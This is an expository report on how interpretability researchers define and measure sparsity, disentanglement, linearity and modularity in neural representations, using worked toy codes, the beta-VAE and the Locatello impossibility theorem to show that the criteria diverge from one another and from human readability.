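# Criteria for interpretable neural representations: sparsity, disentanglement, linearity and modularity

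## What sparse, disentangled, linear and modular mean

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, called its activation vector for that input. Interpretability researchers try to work out which properties of a sentence or an image these vectors represent, and how the network uses them. Training determines the numbers and no programmer labels them, so researchers have looked for signs that people will be able to interpret a representation. Four signs recur in the literature: sparsity, disentanglement, linearity and modularity.

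A program can compute all four properties from activations, weights and labelled data, and none of the definitions involves a human reader. It is an assumption that a representation with one of these properties will also make sense to a person. Testing that assumption requires a definition of "interpretable" that does not already include the property.

### Units, factors and superposition

A unit is one coordinate of a representation, either a neuron or one entry of a code that a second model has learned. A direction is a fixed pattern across several units. A factor is a property of the input that varies, such as the position of an object in an image or the tense of a sentence. A feature is a unit or direction that a researcher proposes as representing one factor or concept, so it need not correspond to a single unit.

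Ideally, each unit would represent one factor. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red, another only for left-facing curves and another only for dog snouts. These neurons are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one concept. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

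A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the hypothesis as $m \gg d$, with $m$ features in $d$ dimensions. The arithmetic is easy to follow with two units and three features, for city names, dates and computer code, whose directions point 120 degrees apart:

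$$w_{\text{city}} = (1,\ 0), \quad w_{\text{date}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_{\text{code}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A text with only a city name produces the activation vector (1, 0). Multiplying this vector entry by entry with each feature's direction and summing the products gives 1 for city, −½ for date and −½ for code. If the next layer discards negative values, as the common ReLU function does, only the city feature remains. A text with a city name and a date gives ½, ½ and −1, so both features are read at half strength. A text with all three features gives the vector (0, 0), the same as a text with none. The scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together. Features interfere less in larger layers because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number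 of dimensions.

In this small layer, the first unit is polysemantic because it responds to all three features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explicitly distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition. Whether a unit is polysemantic depends on what that unit responds to, whereas superposition depends on how many features the whole layer represents. A layer with two features and two units has no superposition, but if the feature directions run diagonally to the axes, each unit responds to both features and is therefore polysemantic.

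### What "interpretable" means and how researchers measure it

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers call models interpretable without defining the word, and mean several different things by it. One meaning is that a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Another, which he calls decomposability, is that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. People may also mean that they understand the training algorithm. Claims about units and features mostly concern decomposability, and Lipton advised against taking it on trust even in simple models, because a part with a clear name can still mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk in a linear model can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

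Later work on the insides of networks requires more than naming what a unit represents. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do and testing those hypotheses. It counts a network's decision-making as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour or reach another practical goal, such as controlling it. For a single unit, this standard means that a person can state what the unit stands for, that the statement predicts the unit's activity on new inputs, and that changing the unit changes the network's behaviour in the way the statement implies. A unit is semantically empty when it scores well on a criterion but matches nothing the network learned, or nothing a person can state.

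Whether people see a common meaning at all is the business of the word intrusion task. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised it for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a document collection into "topics" by giving each topic its own probabilities over words. The experimenter takes the five most probable words of a topic and adds an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in some other one, so that its rarity does not give it away. Subjects see the six words in random order and pick the one that does not belong. In *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow* most people pick *apple*. In *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire* they can only guess. The score, model precision, is the share of the $S$ subjects who find the intruder:

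$$\mathrm{MP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}(\text{subject } s \text{ picks the intruder})$$

Random guessing is right about one time in six. To apply the test to any unit, one ranks words by how strongly they activate it. But the test uses only the top-ranked words, and a unit whose top five words are coherent may also respond more weakly to other things.

Human subjects cannot work through hundreds of thousands of neurons, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. In methods of this family, a language model sees text snippets with a unit's activations on them and proposes a description (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024). A language model then receives the description and new text, and predicts how active the unit is at each token (a word or piece of a word).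 The automated interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) calls this simulation and describes two related methods, detection and fuzzing. Detection involves predicting only whether a whole passage activates the unit, and fuzzing involves predicting which tokens within an activating passage do. Both are scored by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen active example ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one, with 0.5 as chance.

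These scores are high for some bad descriptions. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every case where the unit fires but also many where it does not, while "stop after don't" misses the cases after "won't". Simulation scoring tends to favour the broad description. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show why with a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring set has five texts on which the neuron fires strongly and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about half a percent, so the scoring almost never tests the false half of the description.

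They address this by drawing test sentences from the description itself. Precision is then the share of strings matching the description that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of strings activating the neuron that match the description. The neuron in the example would get a precision of 0.5. Low scores also need careful interpretation, because a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no word for, as OpenAI acknowledged when it announced the GPT-4 method.

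Prediction alone cannot show that the network uses the unit. Huang and colleagues distinguish the concepts a network encodes from those it uses, and only an intervention can tell them apart. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing a unit or fixing it at a constant and observing the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists the usual replacements for an activation $f(x)$: zero, its average over a dataset, or its value $f(\tilde x)$ on some other input $\tilde x$. Zero is simple, but the unit may never take that value in normal use, in which case the resulting damage is little evidence of what the unit normally does.

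Replacing a neuron's value with its value on another input gives a more precise prediction to test. Suppose a network reliably completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024, and a certain neuron is described as carrying the year. Huang and colleagues would record the neuron's value while the network processes "The year after 2001 is", then insert that value while it processes the sentence about 2023. If the description is right, the answer changes to 2002. If the answer stays at 2024, the neuron may still correlate with years, but it does not determine the answer by itself.

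Steering increases or decreases a feature while the model runs, to change the output in a particular way. With a feature direction $w$ and a strength $\alpha$, the usual form is $y' = y + \alpha w$, where $y$ is the activation vector. To steer a single unit, one can multiply its activation by a chosen number. A steering test has to measure both the intended change and everything that should have stayed the same. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) label each sentence for several concepts, such as tense and sentiment, and measure how steering one affects the others.

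### Sparsity

A list of numbers is sparse when most of its entries are zero. The direct measure is the number of non-zero entries, known as L0:

$$\|h\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } h_i \neq 0$$

Training works by small adjustments that lower a loss, and L0 offers nothing to adjust against: the count stays the same while an entry shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1. Researchers usually penalise the sum of absolute values, L1, instead:

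$$\text{loss} = \text{task error} + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. L1 pulls every non-zero entry towards zero with the same force, whatever its size, so small entries tend to end at exactly zero. The pull from a squared penalty weakens as an entry shrinks, which leaves small non-zero values. However, L1 is only a proxy for the number of non-zero entries. The vectors (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0) both have an L1 of 3, although the first has one non-zero entry and the second has three. L1 also shrinks the large entries that one would prefer to leave unchanged.

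The same formulas apply to activations and weights, with quite different results. Sparse activations mean that few units are active for any one input, though different inputs may activate different units. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activation vectors as sparse combinations of learned directions, are designed to produce this kind of sparsity, and Cirillo and colleagues give their loss with an L1 penalty on activations. Sparse weights mean that few connections exist, whatever the input. A network can have one kind of sparsity without the other. For example, each unit may connect to the whole next layer but rarely fire, or connect to only two units but fire on every input. Writers on superposition also call a feature sparse when it rarely occurs in the data, whether or not the activations or weights have many zeros.

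People expected sparsity to make networks easier to interpret because a reader would have only a few active units to consider for each input, or a few connections to trace into each unit. Lipton reports the common claim that sparse linear models are easier to interpret than dense ones, but he thought a linear model with enough inputs could be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

### Disentanglement

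A representation is disentangled when each unit carries information about at most one factor. Other definitions exist, and *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that the field has not settled on one. The most common scores in later work come from *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018). These scores require data for which the experimenter knows the true factors, often computer-generated images.

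The first step is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts each of the $K$ factors from the $L$ units of the representation. The trained probe provides a table of importances, in which $R_{ij}$ measures how much unit $i$ contributes to predicting factor $j$. For a linear probe, $R_{ij}$ is the absolute value of the corresponding weight when all variables are scaled to the same variance. Eastwood and Williams put an L1 penalty on those weights to keep the table sparse, and also use random forests, which can capture non-linear relations.

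The disentanglement score asks how evenly a unit's importance spreads over the factors. Dividing by the unit's total importance turns its row of the table into proportions, and the score is 1 minus the entropy of those proportions:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_{ik}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\,\log_K P_{ij}$$

Entropy is zero when all the importance falls on one factor and greatest when every factor has an equal share. Taking the logarithm to base $K$, the number of factors, makes the maximum entropy 1, so $D_i$ ranges from 0 for a unit that matters equally to all factors to 1 for a unit that matters to only one. The overall score $D$ is the average of the $D_i$, weighted by each unit's total importance, so dead units, which predict nothing, hardly affect it.

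Completeness turns the question round and asks how many units share the work of representing one factor. It normalises each column of the table and takes the logarithm to base $L$, the number of units:

$$\tilde P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} R_{lj}}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \tilde P_{ij}\,\log_L \tilde P_{ij}$$

Informativeness is how well the probe predicts the factors. Eastwood and Williams reported it as a prediction error, so lower was better. Eastwood and colleagues redefined it as 1 minus the error, which makes 1 the best value for all three scores.

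A layer can score well on one measure and poorly on another, as the two-unit layer for cities, dates and code does. If the three features vary independently and equally, an ordinary least-squares probe gives the first unit importances of ⅔ for city, ⅓ for date and ⅓ for code. As proportions these are ½, ¼ and ¼, so $D_1$ is about 0.05. The second unit has zero importance for city and equal importance for date and code, so $D_2$ is about 0.37. Overall $D$ is 0.20, which is poor, but completeness for city is a perfect 1 because only the first unit contributes to predicting it. Informativeness is imperfect, because the probe leaves a third of each factor's variance unexplained.

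People expected disentanglement to make representations easier to interpret because a unit that carries one factor needs only one label, and changing that unit should not affect the other factors.

### Linearity

"Linear" covers two claims that are easy to confuse. Write $z$ for the list of concept values in an input and $y$ for the activation vector. The concepts are linearly encoded when the activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each concept:

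$$y = Wz$$

The columns of $W$ are the directions. The concepts are linearly decodable when a weighted sum of the activations gives each of them back:

$$z = Vy$$

The small layer satisfies the encoding equation by construction, since each text's vector is the sum of its features' directions. It cannot satisfy the decoding equation, because a text with all three features and a text with none have the same activation vector, and no $V$ can map one vector to two different answers. A linear decoder needs at least as many units as concepts to recover every possible combination of concept values, and a layer in superposition has, by definition, fewer units than concepts.

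A quantity can also be decodable without being linearly encoded. Suppose a layer with two units represents a single quantity $z$ as $(z, z^2)$. The first unit gives $z$ exactly, but as $z$ grows, the activation vector traces a curve instead of moving along one direction.

Elhage and colleagues define linear representation in the encoding sense. They require only the step from features to activations to be linear, so the features can be complicated, non-linear functions of the input. They add that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

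The standard way to measure decodability is with a linear probe, a linear model that learns one row of $V$ from labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes find correlations in activations and may not find the variables that drive the network's behaviour.

Eastwood and colleagues offer a graded version of the same idea, called explicitness. They train probes of increasing capacity and plot error against capacity. Explicitness is 1 when the simplest probe already reaches the lowest error, and it falls as the representation requires more complex probes. If the simplest probe is linear, and informativeness and explicitness are both 1, the representation matches the true factors up to an invertible linear transformation, so it contains all of them but may mix them together.

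People expected linearity to help because researchers can look for, measure, and add or subtract a concept that has its own direction, and because a neuron in the next layer can detect it in a single step.

### Modularity

The disentanglement literature uses "modular" differently. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, call a code modular when each dimension conveys information about at most one factor, which is the property defined above as disentanglement. Their "compactness" corresponds to completeness, and they leave it out of their definition of disentangling because they argue that forcing it can make a representation less useful. In the rest of this report, modularity always refers to groups of units.

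Structural modularity is a property of the connections: units fall into groups with many connections inside and few between. To measure it, treat the network as a graph in which units are the nodes and the absolute values of the weights are the strengths of the links. For a division into groups, the normalised cut is

$$\mathrm{Ncut} = \sum_{g} \frac{\mathrm{cut}(g)}{\mathrm{vol}(g)}$$

Here $\mathrm{cut}(g)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $g$, and $\mathrm{vol}(g)$ is the total link strength of each unit in $g$, summed over those units, so a link inside the group counts twice. Take two groups with links of total strength 9 inside each and 2 between them. Each group has a volume of 20, and the normalised cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. With no structure, about half of each group's volume would cross between the groups and the result would be near 1, so low values indicate modularity.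 Dividing by volume keeps the measure from favouring splits that isolate a single unit. Such a unit has few links to cut, but all of them are cut, so it adds a full 1 to the sum.

Functional modularity means that each group does a separate job, and the graph alone cannot establish it. Two groups with no link between them may carry out the same computation side by side. The test is ablation at the level of groups. Remove group $g$, measure the loss on each task $t$, and compare it with the loss of the intact network:

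$$\Delta_{gt} = \text{loss}_t(\text{without } g) - \text{loss}_t(\text{intact})$$

A network is functionally modular to the extent that removing a group of units seriously damages one task and has little effect on the others. The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of factors does for disentanglement, because a group can look specialised only relative to the tasks tested. Duplicated groups also make the results harder to interpret, because removing one may change nothing while its copy remains.

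People expected modularity to help because it would let them study a large network one group of units at a time.

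## Small codes that meet one criterion and fail another

The six codes in this section are invented examples, small enough to check by hand. They show that the four criteria are logically separate, so evidence that a representation meets one is not evidence that it meets the others. Several of the codes describe pictures of a single shape, either a square or a circle, coloured red or blue. The four combinations are equally likely, so knowing the colour does not help to guess the shape.

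### Mixed units in sparse and linear codes

The combination code has four units, one each for red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Only one unit is active for any picture, so the activations are sparse. Colour is linearly decodable, because the red-square and red-circle activations add up to 1 for a red picture and 0 for a blue one. Shape can be decoded in the same way.

Every unit nevertheless mixes the two factors. Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about one variable disappear when one learns another. The colour of a random picture is worth 1 bit. If the red-square unit is active, the colour is certain. If it is silent, as it is for three pictures in four, the chance of red is one third, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The unit therefore carries

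$$1 - \tfrac34 \times 0.918 = 0.311 \text{ bits}$$

about colour and, by symmetry, 0.311 bits about shape. With these values as importances, the disentanglement score D is 0.

Linear-probe weights do not give a unique disentanglement score D. The four activations always sum to 1, so many different weightings give the colour exactly. One puts a weight of 1 on each red unit and 0 on the blue ones. Another puts ½ on each red unit and −½ on each blue one, and adds a constant. Using the first weighting for both factors gives D = 0.5, and using the second gives D = 0. The absolute weights have the same sum in both cases, so an L1 penalty does not favour either.

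A person could easily name these units, since "red square" is a clear concept. But ten binary factors would require 1,024 units.

The rotated code has two units and two continuous factors, say size $s$ and brightness $b$. The factors are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$u_1 = \frac{s+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{s-b}{\sqrt2}$$

This turns the axes by 45 degrees. The two units are independent of each other, and $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$ recovers the size exactly. Both encoding and decoding are linear, but each unit has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with both factors. Eastwood and colleagues use such an evenly mixed linear code as their example of perfect linear recovery with the worst possible D. The next section covers a theorem that relies on such rotations.

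### Codes that a linear probe misreads

In the xor code, the first unit is active for red pictures. The second is active for red circles and blue squares, the pictures for which exactly one of "red" and "square" is true. The units are independent, because the second is active half the time whatever the colour. Together they determine the shape, but neither correlates with it, so a linear fit to shape explains none of the variance (R² = 0). When the four combinations are plotted with one unit on each axis, the squares lie on one diagonal and the circles on the other, so a straight line can classify at most three of the four correctly.

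Whether the xor code counts as disentangled depends on how importance is measured. The second unit alone carries no information about either colour or shape, so if importance is mutual information, this unit gets zero weight and D is 1. A non-linear probe has to use both units to recover the shape, and if it divides the importance for shape equally between them, D is 0.31.

The reordered code has a single unit for a factor with three equally common values: small, medium and large. Their natural order is 0, 1, 2, but the unit stores them as 0, 2, 1. The unit encodes only this factor and loses no information about it, yet a linear fit has an R² of 0.25. Raising the unit's activation steadily changes the size from small to large and then to medium. Eastwood and colleagues prove that perfect disentanglement, completeness and informativeness still allow this kind of relabelling within each factor,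 and ruling it out requires a linear probe.

However, a code can get a low linear score even when its values are in order. In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) built a code in which each unit stores the fifteenth power of one factor between −1 and 1, so a larger factor always gives a larger activation. A disentanglement score based on linear fits gives this code only 0.32, close to the reordered code's 0.25.

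### Separate blocks with mixed units

The two-block code consists of two copies of the rotated code, one mixing size with brightness and the other mixing horizontal with vertical position. Units connect only within their own block, so the normalised cut is 0, the best possible value. Removing the first block destroys the information about size and brightness but leaves the information about position intact. The code is therefore both structurally and functionally modular, although all four of its units are as mixed as those in the rotated code.

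D nevertheless rises from 0 to 0.5, because each unit now ignores two of the four factors. With ten such blocks, it would reach 0.77. Testing more factors can therefore raise D without making any unit easier to read.

### Ridgeway and Mozer's sixteen codes

Ridgeway and Mozer drew a similar catalogue of sixteen codes as scatter plots on two units. They judged each code on disentanglement (which they call "modularity"), compactness and explicitness. A code is compact if each factor occupies only one or a few units, and explicit if a linear separator can pick out each value of a factor. Eight codes are noise-free, and the other eight are noisy versions of them. Only one of the sixteen meets all three criteria. Every combination of passes and failures occurs if a code counts as explicit when just one of its two factors is. Noise makes every code fail on explicitness but doesn't change the other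 verdicts, so a code can keep its factors separate after losing much of the information about them.

Three of the constructed codes closely resemble entries in the catalogue. One entry, like the rotated code, is explicit but neither disentangled nor compact. Another, like the xor code, carries a full bit about a factor that no linear separator can recover. A third resembles the reordered code and has four values of one factor along a single unit. Ridgeway and Mozer count it as disentangled and compact but not explicit, because isolating a middle value takes two thresholds. They would classify it the same way with the values in any order, so their test cannot detect that medium and large are swapped in the reordered code.

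They acknowledge that explicitness depends on what reads the code, since a Gaussian classifier could easily recover the four values. They chose linear separation because the next layer of a network usually takes weighted sums. Their example against compactness is the orientation of an object, which a network can store as one angle or as the pair $(\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$. The pair takes twice as many units, but it places 359 degrees next to 1 degree, whereas a single number puts them at opposite ends of its range.

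Ridgeway and Mozer also proposed a disentanglement score of their own. With $m_{if}$ for the mutual information between unit $i$ and factor $f$, $\theta_i$ for the largest of these values and $N$ for the number of factors, the score for a unit is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{f \neq f^*} m_{if}^2}{\theta_i^2\,(N-1)}$$

where $f^*$ is the unit's main factor. It can differ sharply from D. Sepliarskaia and colleagues describe a code with eleven units and eleven factors, in which each unit has an importance of 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten. D is only 0.6, because entropy gives considerable weight to many small traces. If the same numbers go into Ridgeway and Mozer's formula, which squares them, the score is 0.999.

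### A code that meets all four criteria

The arbitrary-sets code starts from a vocabulary of 1,000 equally common tokens, divided at random into 50 sets of 20. It has 50 units, and each fires on the tokens of one set. With the sets as factors, the code meets every criterion:

- **Sparsity:** one unit in 50 is active for any token.
- **Disentanglement:** a linear probe with an L1 penalty needs only one unit to predict each set, so D is 1.
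- **Linearity:** each set has its own direction, and the unit's activation is the answer.
- **Modularity:** each unit connects only to its own 20 tokens, and removing it affects only that set.

The sets are mutually exclusive, so an active unit also carries a trace of information about the other 49 by ruling them out. If D is computed from mutual information instead of probe weights, these traces lower it to about 0.7, for the reason Sepliarskaia and colleagues identified. Ridgeway and Mozer's score stays above 0.9999.

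Even so, a reader can describe a unit only by listing its tokens. Specifying 20 tokens out of 1,000 takes about 138 bits, and only about one set in a thousand can have a description ten bits shorter, because there are too few short descriptions for all the sets. In a word intrusion test, people would have to guess. A language model given the full list as its description could still predict the unit's activity perfectly, so the unit could get a high automated interpretability score despite this problem.

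### Alignment with the reader's concepts

The arbitrary-sets code has no connection to anyone's existing concepts. In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue for a definition under which a representation is interpretable only to a particular person, and only if its units correspond to concepts that person already has. A doctor may need an explanation that uses the concept "intraepithelial", but the same explanation would mean nothing to a patient.

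They call the correspondence alignment and explain it through a game of transferring names. The person has a knob for each of their own concepts, turns one at a time and watches the units. If they can work out which unit follows which knob, they can give the unit the concept's name. In symbols, unit $M_j$ has to take the form

$$M_j = \mu_j\!\left(H_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\right)$$

Here $H_{\pi(j)}$ is a single human concept, $N_j$ is random noise, and $\mu_j$ always rises or always falls, on average, as the concept increases. Marconato and colleagues prove that dependence on a single concept is disentanglement. Alignment also requires the consistent rise or fall, so it is stricter than disentanglement.

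This definition resolves some of the cases where the scores conflicted. The fifteenth-power code passes. The xor code fails because changing either colour or shape alone changes the second unit, even though that unit has no mutual information with either factor by itself. The reordered code fails because its unit rises and then falls as size increases.

For the rotated code, the answer depends on the factors. Marconato and colleagues extend the definition to blocks of units, which may mix concepts as long as the person can follow the mixture. A person can easily picture a rotated pair of position coordinates, but would find a unit that blends nose shape with sky colour much harder to follow. By this standard, the position block of the two-block code is acceptable, and the block for size and brightness is doubtful. Marconato and colleagues leave open which mixtures a given person can follow.

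The arbitrary-sets code is perfectly aligned with its own 50 sets. An earlier model, *GlanceNets* (2022), was designed to align with the interpretable factors behind the data, which stood in for a person's own concepts. Marconato and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming because those factors and the person's concepts can differ. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 tokens are animal names. A random division scatters them over about 28 of the 50 units. All the tokens in a set produce the same activation vector, so no decoder can separate the animals from the rest, and the best estimate of "animal" explains on average about 5% of its variance. The code is therefore neither disentangled nor decodable with respect to this human concept.

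The reader could instead try to learn new concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that machines have and people lack. They cite an experiment in which four top chess grandmasters learned concepts taken from the chess program AlphaZero. A unit without a familiar name may become readable later. But Hewitt and colleagues expect a new word to stay in use only if it is abstract enough to reuse in many contexts but still informative. A word for one of the 50 sets would fail this test, since knowing nineteen of its tokens would not help anyone guess the twentieth.

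Marconato and colleagues offer definitions and proofs but no experiments on readers. They accept that people can misread aligned units through inattention or overload, and that approximate alignment is often enough. Measuring alignment requires labels from the person reading the units, which are expensive to collect.

### Concept leakage

A unit with a familiar name may also carry information that the name does not cover, which researchers call concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues give the example of units trained to represent the shape and size of a figure. If those units also help to predict whether the figure is near the top-right or bottom-left corner, position has leaked into them. For a label $Y$ that depends only on factors the units should not carry, the leakage is

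$$\Lambda = \max_q \mathbb{E}\,[\log q(Y \mid M)] - \max_r \mathbb{E}\,[\log r(Y)]$$

The first term is the average log-likelihood of the best prediction from the units $M$, and the second is that of the best prediction without them. Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned units have no leakage, but a code can be free of leakage without being aligned.

The arbitrary-sets code is such a case. Each unit encodes only membership of its set, so leakage appears only when someone gives a unit a familiar name. In a random division, about two of the sets will contain three or more animals. A researcher who noticed three animals in a set might label its unit "animal", and the unit's responses to the other 17 tokens would then count as leakage. An explanation that uses this label would be wrong for most of the tokens that activate the unit.

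Most research on leakage concerns concept-based models, which predict labelled concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predict an answer from them. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti, Harbron and colleagues, 2025) introduces scores for leakage between concepts and for leakage about the answer, and finds both kinds in one popular design.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. He trained a bird classifier with 22 labelled concepts and 500 additional unlabelled units, and penalised errors that remained when all the concepts had their true values. The classifier reached 73% accuracy, against 48% for a model restricted to the 22 concepts, and predicted the concepts almost as well as that model. For each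 species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted units, about as many as two training runs of the restricted model shared. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

These results are good evidence that leakage need not change how a model uses its labelled concepts. However, the additional accuracy presumably comes through the 500 unlabelled units, and inspecting the 22 concepts does not show what those units contribute.

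## Separating the factors of an image without labels

Researchers have also trained networks to produce disentangled codes. Images are rarely labeled with the factors behind them, so many researchers tried to recover the factors from the images alone. The best-known attempt is the beta-VAE, a modified variational autoencoder.

### The beta-VAE loss

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each unit of the code $z$. Each unit's value is drawn from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the image from $z$. After training, researchers usually skip the random draw and use the means as the representation.

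Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *beta-VAE*, multiplied one term of the usual loss by a coefficient $\beta$:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\,[\log p(x|z)] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. Here $q(z|x)$ is the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to the image, and $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the original image when it receives the code. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior $p(z)$, in which every unit is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. For a single unit it equals

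$$\tfrac12\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right)$$

A unit with mean 0 and variance 1 for every image carries no information, and its penalty is zero. When an image gives the unit a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the decoder receives a precise value, and the penalty is 3.8.

An ordinary VAE has $\beta = 1$, and Higgins and colleagues raised it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, explain the effect by averaging the second term over all images, which splits it in two:

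$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The first part is the mutual information between image and code, and the second is the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. A larger $\beta$ therefore limits how much information the code can carry about the image and pushes the units towards statistical independence. If the real factors vary independently, independent units might match them.

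Independence is not enough for this, because the rotated Gaussian code also has independent units. But the encoder adds separate noise to each unit, and that can favour one factor per unit. Suppose that position and size are Gaussian with variance 1, that the networks are linear, and that the reconstruction error is 8 times the squared error in position plus 2 times the squared error in size. If each factor has its own unit, the encoder can add little noise to position and more to size. If both units mix the factors at 45 degrees, noise in either unit harms both factors equally. With the best noise levels for each code, the separated code has the lower loss, by

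$$\beta \ln \frac{(8+2)/2}{\sqrt{8 \times 2}} = \beta \ln \tfrac54 \approx 0.22\,\beta$$

Raising $\beta$ widens this gap and increases the penalty on precision. At $\beta = 4$, the best noise variance for the size unit reaches 1, so the code contains no information about size. If the two factors affect the pixels equally, as horizontal and vertical position might, the gap is zero and both codes have the same loss.

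### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can recover the factors from images alone without further assumptions. Take any two or more independent factors $z$ with a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every output depends on every input almost everywhere:

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

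The proof constructs such a map in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value by its percentile. The factors are now independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard normal variable.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, such as a rotation by 45 degrees. Independent standard normals form a round cloud, so their distribution stays the same, but each new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
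4. Undo the second step and then the first, which restores the original distributions.

For example, let position and size be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose an object has position 0.9 and size 0.5. The corresponding standard normal values are 1.28 and 0. The 45-degree mixture turns both into 0.91, and converting back gives the code (0.82, 0.82). If the object moves to position 0.5 and keeps its size, the code becomes (0.5, 0.5), so both units change even though only position did.

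A decoder that first applies the inverse of $f$ can produce exactly the same images from the mixed code as the original decoder produces from the true factors. Training uses only the images, which provide no evidence about whether the true factors or the mixed code generated them. Locatello and colleagues thought the result might not surprise specialists, since Hyvärinen and Pajunen had published a similar one for nonlinear independent component analysis in 1999. They added an explicit way to construct completely mixed factors, including for distributions that a plain rotation would alter.

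The theorem covers arbitrary image generators, so it does not show how often a particular method finds the right factors in practice. Locatello and colleagues concluded that success depends on inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) and on data that suit those biases. The separate noise in a VAE is one such bias. In the example above, it favours directions that differ in their effect on the pixels, which may not be the ones a person would name.

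### Random seeds and methods in 12,000 models

To test existing methods, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Four were existing datasets, including dSprites, which contains small white figures that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. The other three were versions of dSprites with coloured figures, noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the figures. The team compared the beta-VAE with five related methods, some of which penalise only the statistical dependence between units. They trained each method on each dataset with 50 random seeds for each of six penalty strengths. The seeds determine the network's initial weights and other chance elements of training. All models used the same network architecture with ten units.

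The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. This is a serious problem for a method meant to work without labels, because computing the scores requires the true factors. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels were not reliable for identifying the better models.

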